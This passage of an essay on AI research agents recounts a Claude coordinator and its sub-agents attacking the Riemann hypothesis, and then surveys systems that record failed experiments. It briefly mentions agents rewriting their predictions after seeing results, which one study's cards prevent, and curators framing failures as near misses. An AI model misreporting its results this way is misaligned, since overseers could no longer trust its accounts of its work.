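About ten days later, Sumner told Claude to resume. A new instance of the model, the coordinator, read the list and sorted the ideas into four groups: restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that merely agreed with it, and near-tautologies. It told Sumner that none was a partial proof, and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Sumner told it to attack the problem anyway.

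The coordinator then launched 60 sub-agents over a little more than two days. Each was a separate copy of Claude that saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* sorts them by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the hypothesis, refuted, closed or unused | 30 |
| The two arguments behind the theorem | 2 |
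| Work that helped the paper but not its proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Refereeing and checking | 13 |
| Writing the paper and searching the literature | 2 |

(Sumner's interruption cancelled two of the 30 attempts before they ran.)

According to Anthropic's account, the coordinator in the second session used the list of 106 failed ideas only to tell sub-agents what not to repeat, and neither of the two arguments behind that session's success came from the list. Several entries may be an exception. They described a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the signs in a finite matrix, which is close to the idea that later worked. The coordinator had read these entries, but it isn't clear from the logs whether they prompted the idea.

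Claude wrote this account from the logs, and no human edited it. Claude's judgement about where its ideas came from deserves some caution, though it had no obvious reason to play down the list. The list may still have saved time by keeping Claude from repeating failed ideas. Nobody ran the second session without the list, so there is no way to tell how much.

### Worlds where the hypothesis is false

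An agent that fails to find a proof in a few hours learns very little about whether one exists, because it would almost certainly have failed even if one did. If it failed this way with thirty different methods, each method would still be almost as promising as before.

The campaign got more out of its failures by asking what they had in common. The zeta function's special properties include a mirror symmetry, the functional equation, which relates its value at *s* to its value at 1 − *s*, and the Euler product, which rewrites the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. Other functions have some of these properties but also have zeros off the line. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, for example, has a similar symmetry but no Euler product. An argument for the Riemann hypothesis that uses only the symmetry would also apply to this function, where the conclusion is false, so the argument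 must contain a mistake or need something more.

Other model worlds keep the product and lose the symmetry. They start from an invented set of "primes" and multiply them together to make their own whole numbers. The coordinator sketched one that is easy to picture. Delete ordinary primes at random, with a probability that rises and falls in waves as the primes get larger, and keep only the whole numbers that have no deleted prime as a factor. If the waves have the right shape, the zeta function of the remaining numbers should have zeros off the line. (The sub-agent that examined such systems reported that the case was essentially a known theorem.)

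One sub-agent built a barrier checker, a program that takes a proposed idea and looks for a model world that defeats it. The checker ruled out all 106 ideas on the list. According to the coordinator, no model world combined the functional equation, the Euler product at every prime, and a limit on the size of the function's coefficients, but every smaller set of these properties held in at least one model world. Any proof would therefore have to use all three. Sumner saw this as momentum. The coordinator replied that it had only rederived what experts already believed, and that identifying the obstacle did not show how to get past it.

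A barrier of this kind rules out every argument that relies only on the listed properties, including arguments nobody has thought of, but it doesn't rule out arguments that use an additional property. Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons also had precise limits, and the trouble came from the guess they added about deeper networks.

How much a rejection rules out also depends on the goal. A model world with a few zeros off the line contradicts a proof that all zeros are on it, but not a proof that two thirds are. So an idea the checker barred could still have been useful for the weaker question. Rechecking the 106 ideas against that question would have been a better use of the list than avoiding them, but the coordinator apparently never tried it.

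### An obstruction left for twelve hours

The important result came from a sub-agent whose task the coordinator had labelled a moonshot. The task was to construct a mathematical space whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis. Within half an hour, the sub-agent showed that any construction of the kind it was considering would work only if a statement equivalent to the hypothesis already held, so the construction was no easier than the original problem.

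The agent also measured what went wrong. A quantity computed from the primes, which should have behaved like a density, was negative along a fifth to two fifths of the critical line at moderate heights. An operator built from it had dozens to hundreds of negative eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how much an operator stretches space in its main directions. The corresponding space is indefinite, meaning that the square of a length can be negative, which never happens in an ordinary space. The coordinator told Sumner about the result and did nothing more with it for twelve hours.

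By then nearly every other attempt had come back negative, and Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator proposed seven, and wrote that they came from what that night's agents had found rather than from the general literature. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the message. One of the seven ideas was to count the negative directions in the space. Under an existing theorem, certain operators on a space with only *k* negative directions can have at most *k* pairs of eigenvalues off the real line. If zeros off the critical line corresponded to such pairs, a limit on the number of negative directions would also limit the number of those zeros.

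The coordinator wrote that message at the time, so it is good evidence that the obstruction prompted the new direction. The new direction also came only after a person's request, just as the agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed returned to its training settings only after someone told it to.

### Counting the positive directions

The new sub-agent worked with the Weil form, a rule that assigns a number to each of a large family of test functions. The rule can be computed from the zeros or from the primes. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the number is never negative. Each zero on the line adds a square, *a*², which is positive. A pair of zeros off the line adds a term like 2*ab*, which is the same as

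½(*a* + *b*)² − ½(*a* − *b*)²

or one positive square and one negative. So every bad pair contributes one negative direction, as the coordinator had guessed.

But a computer can handle only a limited set of test functions, and limiting the set can hide negative directions but not create them. The number of negative directions found is therefore a lower bound on the number of bad pairs, and the plan needed an upper bound. Within an hour of its launch, the agent had written that the count would be zero in every range it could compute and that there was "nothing to fit". As it had predicted, it found no negative directions with primes up to a million and heights from 50 to 1,000, whereas the earlier agent's density implied about 700.

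The operator that inspired the idea, which had hundreds of negative eigenvalues, turned out not to be a restriction of the Weil form. The coordinator had based its plan on a misreading of the obstruction, but the obstruction was still useful because it led an agent to examine the signs of the Weil form.

The agent then turned the argument round and counted positive directions. Suppose a stretch of the strip contains *N* zeros, of which *n* are on the line and 2*p* form bad pairs. Each zero on the line can supply one positive direction, and so can each pair, so the number of positive directions *P* is at most *n* + *p*. Since *N* = *n* + 2*p*, it follows that

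*n* ≥ 2*P* − *N*

If there are 100 zeros and at least 75 positive directions, at least 50 zeros must be on the line. (Zeros that coincide complicate the count, but the inequality survives if *n* counts only distinct ones.)

The lower limit on *P* comes from the primes. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues and the sum of their squares can be computed without knowing the eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *P* is at least the first sum squared, divided by the second. For the Weil form this bound is three quarters of *N*, so 2*P*/*N* − 1 is at least one half.

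The coordinator's first response to Sumner was "my prior is that it's wrong". It launched three referees, also copies of Claude, gave each a different step to attack, and forbade them to read each other's reports. One referee tested the method on hundreds of invented zeros, all off the critical line, to see whether it would wrongly certify any as being on the line. It never did. The same referee found a gap in the write-up and proposed a repair.

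### From one half to two thirds

Sumner then asked for two thirds. The coordinator gave a second sub-agent a long brief, which included an inequality it had already considered and set aside. Every real number μ satisfies

μ² ≥ 2μ − 1

because (μ − 1)² can't be negative. Applied to all the eigenvalues together, this gives *P* ≥ ⅔*N*, which is worse than the ¾*N* from Cauchy–Schwarz. The coordinator had dismissed it for that reason and recommended a different line of attack.

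The recommended approach failed, but the sub-agent found a way to apply the dismissed inequality while keeping the zeros on the line separate from the bad pairs. Used this way, the inequality limits *n* directly, which shows that at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line. The earlier calculation was correct but covered only one way of using the inequality.

An infrastructure error stopped this agent while it was writing up its work. The coordinator looked through the agent's files, found a five-line proof, checked it line by line and restarted the agent within minutes. A loop that treated the crash as a failed attempt would have discarded the result. A better choice of test functions raised the figure from two thirds to 67.25%, which Anthropic reports as 67.2%.

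Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the result, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee to produce a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof.

Both breakthroughs came from sub-agents that departed from their instructions. The coordinator had given them the right object and goal, but both times it had predicted the wrong method. If it had asked the first agent only whether the negative count worked, the correct answer would have been no, and the work could have ended there.

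### The proof in November

Anthropic did not expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 30 September OpenAI announced a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first result to keep the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the strip. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a case of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. One of the August sub-agents had searched for a result of this type in a particular family of functions and found that every candidate cancelled out, which ended that search but left open whether such a result could be proved another way.

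On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day, according to Fukui (2026) in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. By 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

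Understanding the proof has taken longer. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Liu (2026) has since written it out in full in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, following Sernau's version and without relying on the Lean code.

The idea comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which involves counting the points on a curve. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones as often as they repeat. So if it has a zero repeated *m* times at each point, there can be at most *D*/*m* points, and more repetition gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a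 highly symmetric function of one kind into a function of another kind.

### Whether August had closed the same route

Several of the tools in the November proof also appear among the attempts that the August campaign closed:

| Tool | In August | In November |
|---|---|---|
| Theta lifts | A "theta tower", meant to produce positive quantities away from the critical line; "no escape" | A chain of about √*x* lifts, for a sum over primes up to *x*, stands in for repeated zeros |
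| Periods (integrals of highly symmetric functions) | Two attempts, one of them to see how far known positivity formulas reach; neither led to a proof | A comparison of periods limits the size of a determinant from below |
| Iwasawa theory (the study of arithmetic in infinite towers of number systems) | Tried in a setting tied to the real numbers; closed | Limits the size of certain groups attached to the functions in the proof |

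The November column follows Liu and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The August and November work share tools, but their purposes seem to differ. In August the agents wanted a quantity that had to be positive, while in November the tools give a one-sided bound on a sum over primes, from which the hypothesis follows. A record that theta lifts had failed would have been badly misleading by November, but a record that a theta tower gives no positivity away from the critical line may still be correct.

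The coordinator had also grouped together ideas that only restated the hypothesis in an equivalent form. It was fair not to count these as partial proofs, but equivalence is a poor reason to avoid an idea. The November proof centres on a limit that implies the hypothesis, and to anyone who couldn't prove the limit, reducing the problem to it would have looked like another restatement.

The August attempts were also much smaller than the later work. The whole campaign took a little over two days, while Maier dates the work listed in Alpöge's note from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge is a number theorist and contributed the analogy with Stepanov's method. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes Quanta Magazine's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. One sub-agent working on a theta tower for a few hours was unlikely to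 get as far, even if it had started with the right approach.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, so it isn't yet clear whether the August agent abandoned an early version of the November route or was working on something unrelated that used the same tool. A number theorist could probably settle this by reading that agent's report beside Liu's account. If the November proof gets past the step that stopped the agent, the agent gave up too early. If the proof never needs that step, the August failure was valid but had no bearing on it.

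## What to record about a failed experiment and when to reopen it

The August agent's report is a starting point for checking whether it gave up on theta lifts too early. Most failed experiments leave much less behind. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which nothing that researchers study has a real effect. Chance makes 5% of their studies significant, journals publish those, and the other 95% stay in file drawers.

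The number of unpublished studies is unknown, but Rosenthal showed how to calculate how many it would take to make a published finding non-significant. His method adds up the *z* scores of the *k* published studies and assumes that the hidden studies average zero. With *X* hidden studies, the combined score is Σ*z*/√(*k* + *X*), which falls below the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 when *X* exceeds (Σ*z*)²/2.71 − *k*. For ten published studies with a *z* of 2 each, that takes 138 hidden studies, but for one such study it takes only one.

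Failures stay hidden partly because papers have no room for them. Alexander Norquist, a Haverford College chemist who makes crystals from metal oxides and organic molecules, told the college that a paper on five new compounds describes five reactions, though finding the right conditions may have taken a hundred. *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, in Scientific American, reports that his laboratory had nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work, many of them failures that nobody had digitized.

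In 2016 Paul Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues entered these reactions into a database, added the physical properties of the ingredients, and trained a model to predict which new reactions would produce crystals. They tested it on 34 organic ingredients that were not in its training data. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the model's recommended reactions worked, compared with 78% of those chosen by experienced chemists. The comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the model was trained on successes and failures together. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a later talk on this work, adds that leaving out the failures made models overconfident.

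Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, measured more directly how much failures contribute. Their model predicts the product of a reaction. Further training on 22 successful reactions left it at 54.9% correct, no better than before. Adding 748 failed reactions to those 22 raised it to 58.6%, while training on 220 successes and no failures raised it to 68.5%. By the crude measure of points gained per added reaction, one success was worth about 14 failures. Failures helped when successes were scarce, as they usually are early in a research direction.

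### A record with fixed fields

Research agents have no careers to protect and storage is cheap, so they could keep a record of every failure. But a log entry that reads only "discard" is of little use to the next agent. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes that a separate agent, the curator, write a short record of each failed attempt. The curator sees the code, the output and any notes but doesn't take part in the attempt, so it has less reason to describe a failure as a near miss.

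Part of the record is free text describing what the agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. The curator has to choose the rest from fixed lists.

| Field | What it covers | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where the fault lay | Implementation, communication or method (for work on equations, also hypothesis or measurement) |
| Scope | How far the failure reaches | Local, limited to a range of conditions, or general |
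| Degree | How the result bears on the idea | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artefact, or overclaimed |
| Action | What the next agent should do | Retry, change method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route |
| Risk | What could go wrong later | Low-risk omission, medium-risk drift, or high-risk false progress |

Filling in the layer field requires the curator to decide whether the idea or one of its auxiliary assumptions failed (the Duhem–Quine question). For Grok 4.5's scaling mistake in row normalization, a good curator would have chosen "implementation", "local", "inconclusive" and "retry". A curator who writes free prose can avoid making these choices.

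Before proposing an experiment, the next agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the choice by citing the specific failure in the record. A person can later see which past failure ruled out an approach, and the agent can overrule a bad record.

Wang's list has no field for the power of the test, so a reader can't tell whether "contradicted" is based on one seed or 16. It also has no field for what would make the idea worth trying again.

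### What the records achieved

Wang tested the records with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific programming tasks that a program can check. In the self-debugging condition, the agent had three rounds and saw its earlier code and error messages.

| Method | Tasks passed | Memory shown to the last attempt (tokens) | Median total use per task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not given |
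| New attempt without memory | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not given |
| New attempt with a record of one failure | 14 (36.8%) | 296 | 53,000 |
| Self-debugging | 17 (44.7%) | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| New attempt with one record of three failures | 18 (47.4%) | 795 | 101,000 |

With a record of one failure, the agent solved two more tasks than in a new attempt without memory. With a record of three failures, it solved one more than with self-debugging, but it also had a fourth attempt, which could explain the extra task. Wang's claim that records save tokens applies only to the memory shown to the agent. Including the curator's work and the additional attempt, the longer record used almost twice as many tokens as self-debugging.

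A good record can lead to a method that works. In one task, an agent tried three times to predict one person's brain signals from another's with a neural network. All three runs exceeded the time limit because the computer had no graphics processor. The agent had changed the batch size, learning-rate schedule and network size, but the curator recognized the three runs as one failure and recommended plain linear regression, which passed. The timeouts aren't evidence against neural networks on faster hardware, so the record should also include a recommendation to reconsider them if a graphics processor becomes available.

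The results were more striking on a pair of equations that describe waves interacting with a current. Agents first tested simulation methods on these equations and simpler ones, leaving 43 negative and 15 positive records. Other agents then tried three new tasks. They solved none without records, one with only the positive records, and all three with only the negative records or with both. But three tasks are very few, and even if records made no difference, three results that differed would all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

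The negative records also contained some of the answers. In one question, a shock-like wave front overtakes a smaller wave, and simulations of it break down unless they include enough artificial friction. A negative record listed amounts of friction that had been too small and one that had worked on the same front. Wang acknowledges that the agent would have had no guide to the right amount without it. So the experiment supports recording a failure together with the nearest thing that worked, but it doesn't show that recording failures alone would have been enough.

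Records can also mislead. When agents moved to a different pair of equations, they solved none of four tasks without records, two with the old records, three with records made for the new equations, and three with both sets. On one task, the old records led the agent to a family of methods that had worked before but became unstable under the new equations. On another, the agent succeeded with the old records alone but failed with both sets. With one result per condition, these differences could be chance, but there is no sign that more records are always better.

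### A crash recorded as a zero

*Negative Result Repository* is a prototype that uses an agent's log of past experiments to give advice on new ones. The log covers 21 experiments on an image classifier, run with a version of Karpathy's loop, and 18 failed. Each experiment has one line with its accuracy, running time, status and a short description. The prototype sorts the failures by type, finds the ones most similar to a new proposal, and estimates the proposal's chance of success.

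The prototype gives "add residual connections" a 0% chance of success and advises the agent to avoid it. Residual connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, and most large neural networks use them. The log shows one attempt, which crashed after 0.0 minutes with a recorded accuracy of zero. The prototype also cites a 25% crash rate among architecture changes, but there were only four of those, and the one that crashed appears to be this same attempt, counted a second time.

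A run that stops before training starts can't show an improvement, so under the update rule it should not change belief in the idea. Three of the 21 experiments succeeded, so 14% would have been a more sensible starting estimate than zero.

The prototype also gives 0% to AdamW, an optimizer, because accuracy fell by 26.5 points when the agent switched to it. The learning rate had been set to 0.01 for a different optimizer, and AdamW's usual default is a tenth of that. If the agent kept 0.01 after the switch, this test was probably unsound too. The advice against raising the learning rate to 0.02 is much better supported, because the agent had tried 0.015 and 0.1 and both were worse.

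The prototype's author calls all three recommendations correct, but notes that the probabilities are rough rules of thumb and that nobody has tested the system in a live loop. The author estimates that it would have prevented two redundant experiments, saving about two minutes of computing. That saving is too small to justify ruling out residual connections permanently.

In Wang's format, with two fields added, the entry could look like this:

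| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tried | Residual connections in a small image classifier, one run |
| Observed | Crash before training, with no accuracy measured |
| Layer | Implementation |
| Scope | Local: this piece of code only |
| Degree | Inconclusive |
| Action | Retry. Check first that each layer's input and output have the same shape, since the two can't be added otherwise |
| Risk | Low-risk omission: a later agent may skip a useful idea |
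| Power of the test | None |
| Reopen | Now, and again if the network grows beyond about 20 layers |

The second reopening condition is needed because the repaired version may well fail too. When Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual connections in 2015, they found almost no change in accuracy for an 18-layer network but a clear improvement for a 34-layer one. The prototype's network seems to have only a few layers, so a sound null result there would be a good reason to leave the connections out of that network but a weak reason to leave them out of a deeper one.

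A reopening condition works best if a program can check it. For example, an agent can check the number of layers against a threshold of 20 every time it edits the network. "If circumstances change" is too vague to check this way. The Google DeepMind team's condition for returning to sparse autoencoders, significant progress on the core problems, is more specific but still needs a person to judge it. For Mixup and label smoothing, which failed on CIFAR-10 and helped on CIFAR-100, the condition could have been a drop in the number of images per class.

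### Finding the cause of a failure

A curator can fill in the layer field only if the cause of the failure is clear, and often it isn't. A flat score may come from a wrong hypothesis, a measure that can't detect the effect, or a bug. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* that agents usually settle on one explanation too soon, then either adjust small settings or throw the whole idea away.

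The SAGE system asks a language model for three to five possible causes of a failure, each with evidence from the run. A second instance of the model, told to be sceptical, scores how serious and well supported each cause is. A fixed rule then chooses the response to the top-scoring cause. The response can be a small adjustment, a redesigned experiment or, for a fatal flaw, a new hypothesis. Runs that produced no measurements go to a separate repair step. After dropping a hypothesis, SAGE stores a profile of the failure and rejects new hypotheses that are too similar.

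SAGE also can't drop a hypothesis if a judge is at least 60% confident that the run produced valid data. It must refine the method instead, even if the effect was small or negative. This protects weak but genuine findings, but it covers the wrong cases for preventing ideas from being dropped on thin evidence, because valid data are the best reason to drop an idea. SAGE dropped hypotheses on only two of its 12 test topics. A "phantom run" is logged as a reason for both, and in one case that meant there were no usable data.

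SAGE produced measured results on 11 of the 12 topics, compared with five when Ma and colleagues switched the diagnosis off. Infrastructure faults caused two of the failures without the diagnosis. Excluding those two topics, SAGE produced results on nine of ten with the diagnosis and five of ten without it. A blind reviewer scored SAGE's work at 52.0 out of 100, against 48.2 for The AI Scientist v2 and 24.8 for SAGE without the diagnosis. A stricter review gave SAGE's papers 2 or 3 out of 10. These tests measure whether SAGE can get an experiment to run, but not how often it drops a good idea.

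SAGE is built on AutoResearchClaw, which carries lessons from one project to the next. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, give each lesson a severity *s* between 0 and 1, and reduce its weight as it ages:

*w* = *s* × 2^(−Δ*t*/30)

where Δ*t* is the lesson's age in days. A lesson has half its original weight after a month, an eighth after three months, and about a five-thousandth after a year. In effect, this reopens every failure on a schedule. It's better than never reopening anything, but age is a poor guide to whether a failure still applies. The proof that a single threshold unit can't compute XOR will always hold, while a memory crash may stop mattering the day someone installs a larger graphics card.

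Without its lesson store, AutoResearchClaw completed nine of ten topics instead of all ten, and the average quality of its papers fell from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10. Liu and colleagues took the best of three runs per topic, so the difference is small enough to be luck.

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a different problem, agents rewriting their predictions after seeing the results. Their agents train a simulated four-legged robot to walk between obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent writes on a card its prediction and the result that would count against that prediction, and can't change either afterwards. After the experiment, other agents analyse what went wrong and write down the next open question.

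The cards led to the best trained robot in the study. Two consecutive experiments had failed, and the analysis traced both failures to the demonstrations the robot learned from. In about 8.65 million frames, the expert never stepped sideways. The agents generated new demonstrations that included sidestepping and braking, and the score rose to 91 out of 100, from about 79 at the start. If the agents had only logged "discard" twice, they would have had no reason to examine the demonstrations.

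In another case, a method that had the robot predict points along its future path had been the project's worst performer, scoring 63. The cause was the software that steered the robot from point to point, which could not move it sideways. Changing how far ahead the software looked and adding a small sideways correction raised the score to 78. The project had recorded a fault in the implementation as a failure of the method.

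A card's verdict can also mislead. One agent predicted a gain of at least 3 points, got 2.6, and recorded the experiment as falsified. The verdict was accurate about the prediction, but a later agent that reads only the verdict will conclude that a method which improved the score doesn't work. The 0.4-point shortfall is also smaller than the margins on three-seed results in the study, which are roughly 0.6 to 2.4 points. Clear failures get only one seed. A card should therefore show the size of the effect and its margin beside the verdict.

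Sharing records of failures also matters. In one version of the system, research streams couldn't see each other's failures, and seven of them identified the same fault in the demonstrations before one acted on it. In the other, an AI model of the researcher's preferences advised every stream, and it passed news of a failure from one stream to another within a day. Different people ran the two versions, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

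| Study | What the system does with a failure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Scores several possible causes, then applies a fixed rule | With and without the diagnosis, 12 topics | Measured results on 11 topics against 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stores lessons that fade with age | With and without the store, 10 topics | Quality 5.62 against 5.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixes predictions in advance and keeps failed explanations | With and without the model of preferences, 11 streams | Agents falsified 20 of 27 hypotheses with it and 19 of 27 without |

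Both versions in the last row used the cards, so the study doesn't measure how much the cards themselves contribute.

### Counting an old failure for less

An agent doesn't have to choose between trusting an old failure completely and ignoring it. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, developed a way to give old data partial weight, mainly for medical studies that follow similar earlier ones. Write *L*(θ | *D*₀) for the probability of the old data *D*₀ if the true effect is θ, and π₀(θ) for the belief held before those data. The belief to bring to the new study is then proportional to

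*L*(θ | *D*₀)^*a*₀ × π₀(θ)

where the weight *a*₀ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update, and 0 ignores the old data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the weight as the fraction of the old patients that count, so an old trial of 200 patients at a weight of one half counts as 100.

To apply this to a null result, raise its likelihood ratio to the power *a*₀ before updating. For the good test from the first section, this gives:

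| Weight | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |

The weight can also correct for failures that share a cause. In the first section, twelve null results from the same code lowered a 20% belief to about 11%. Treating them as independent with a weight of 0.48 gives the same figure.

The power prior treats an old experiment as if it had collected less data. This suits an old test that was somewhat different from the new one, but not one that may be irrelevant. At full weight, the three neutron searches in the cold fusion section would lower a 50% belief to about 0.1%. With a power prior of one half, they would lower it to about 3%. If there is instead a 50% chance that they are irrelevant, belief falls only to 33%. A record should make clear which kind of doubt applies, because a very strong old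 result can settle the matter even at half weight, but its strength can't remove doubt about its relevance.

Choosing the weight is the hard part. Ibrahim and Chen let the investigator set it, or start from a range of weights and let the data adjust it. They recommend trying several choices, because the starting weight can determine whether a treatment appears to work. In their example, they used a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 823 patients to help analyse a smaller one with 183. When they started from an average weight of 0.5, the data brought it down to 0.02, and the range of plausible effects included zero. When they started from 0.99, the weight ended at 0.53 and the range just excluded zero.

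New data give little help in choosing how much weight to give an earlier result. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, treated every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, then updated using repeats of a psychology experiment by other laboratories. One repeat found exactly the same effect as the original, yet the plausible weights ranged from 0.12 to 1. Even perfect agreement between two enormous studies would raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6. Disagreement is more informative. A repeat that found an effect twice as large put the most likely weight near 0.05, though values up to 0.62 remained plausible.

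An agent can't tell from a single retest how far to trust its old failures. If it has hundreds of records, it could learn more by retesting a random sample of each type, such as crashes, losses on one seed, and losses on several seeds, and checking how often the results in each type reverse.

An agent that wants to return to a favourite idea can give its earlier failure a low weight, and one that wants to finish its paper can give the failure a high weight. It would be safer for the curator to record the weights when the experiment fails. For a failed training method, these might be 1 for the same data and model, 0.5 for a model twice the size, and 0.1 for new data. The numbers would be guesses, but the curator would have made them before anyone had a reason to want to reopen the idea.

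### What reopening takes up

Retesting every discarded change after each improvement would take far too long. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes and discarded 680 in two days. If the improvements had come at even intervals, retesting every earlier discard after each one would have added about 7,100 runs, or nearly 25 days. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 360 useless changes would also have passed by chance. If the agent had retested only the discards whose reopening conditions were met, and each improvement had met those of one discard in 20, the extra runs would have taken about 30 hours.

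Wang's rule also makes the agent read every record before each experiment. At Wang's 296 tokens per record, 680 records would take about 200,000 tokens. A large project would need to merge records that describe the same failure, as the curator did with the three timeouts, or search for the relevant ones, as the prototype does. A search can miss an important record, so an agent should still check every record's reopening conditions, which a simple program can do without a language model.

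Writing a record also uses tokens. With one record, the curator used about 19,000 of the 53,000 tokens a task needed. That is reasonable for the channel-attention agent, whose typical run took 2.5 hours, or for a failure that took hours of reasoning to understand. The prototype's experiments took about a minute each, and for experiments that short, it makes more sense to save the code and the seed and rerun the test when someone wants the answer.
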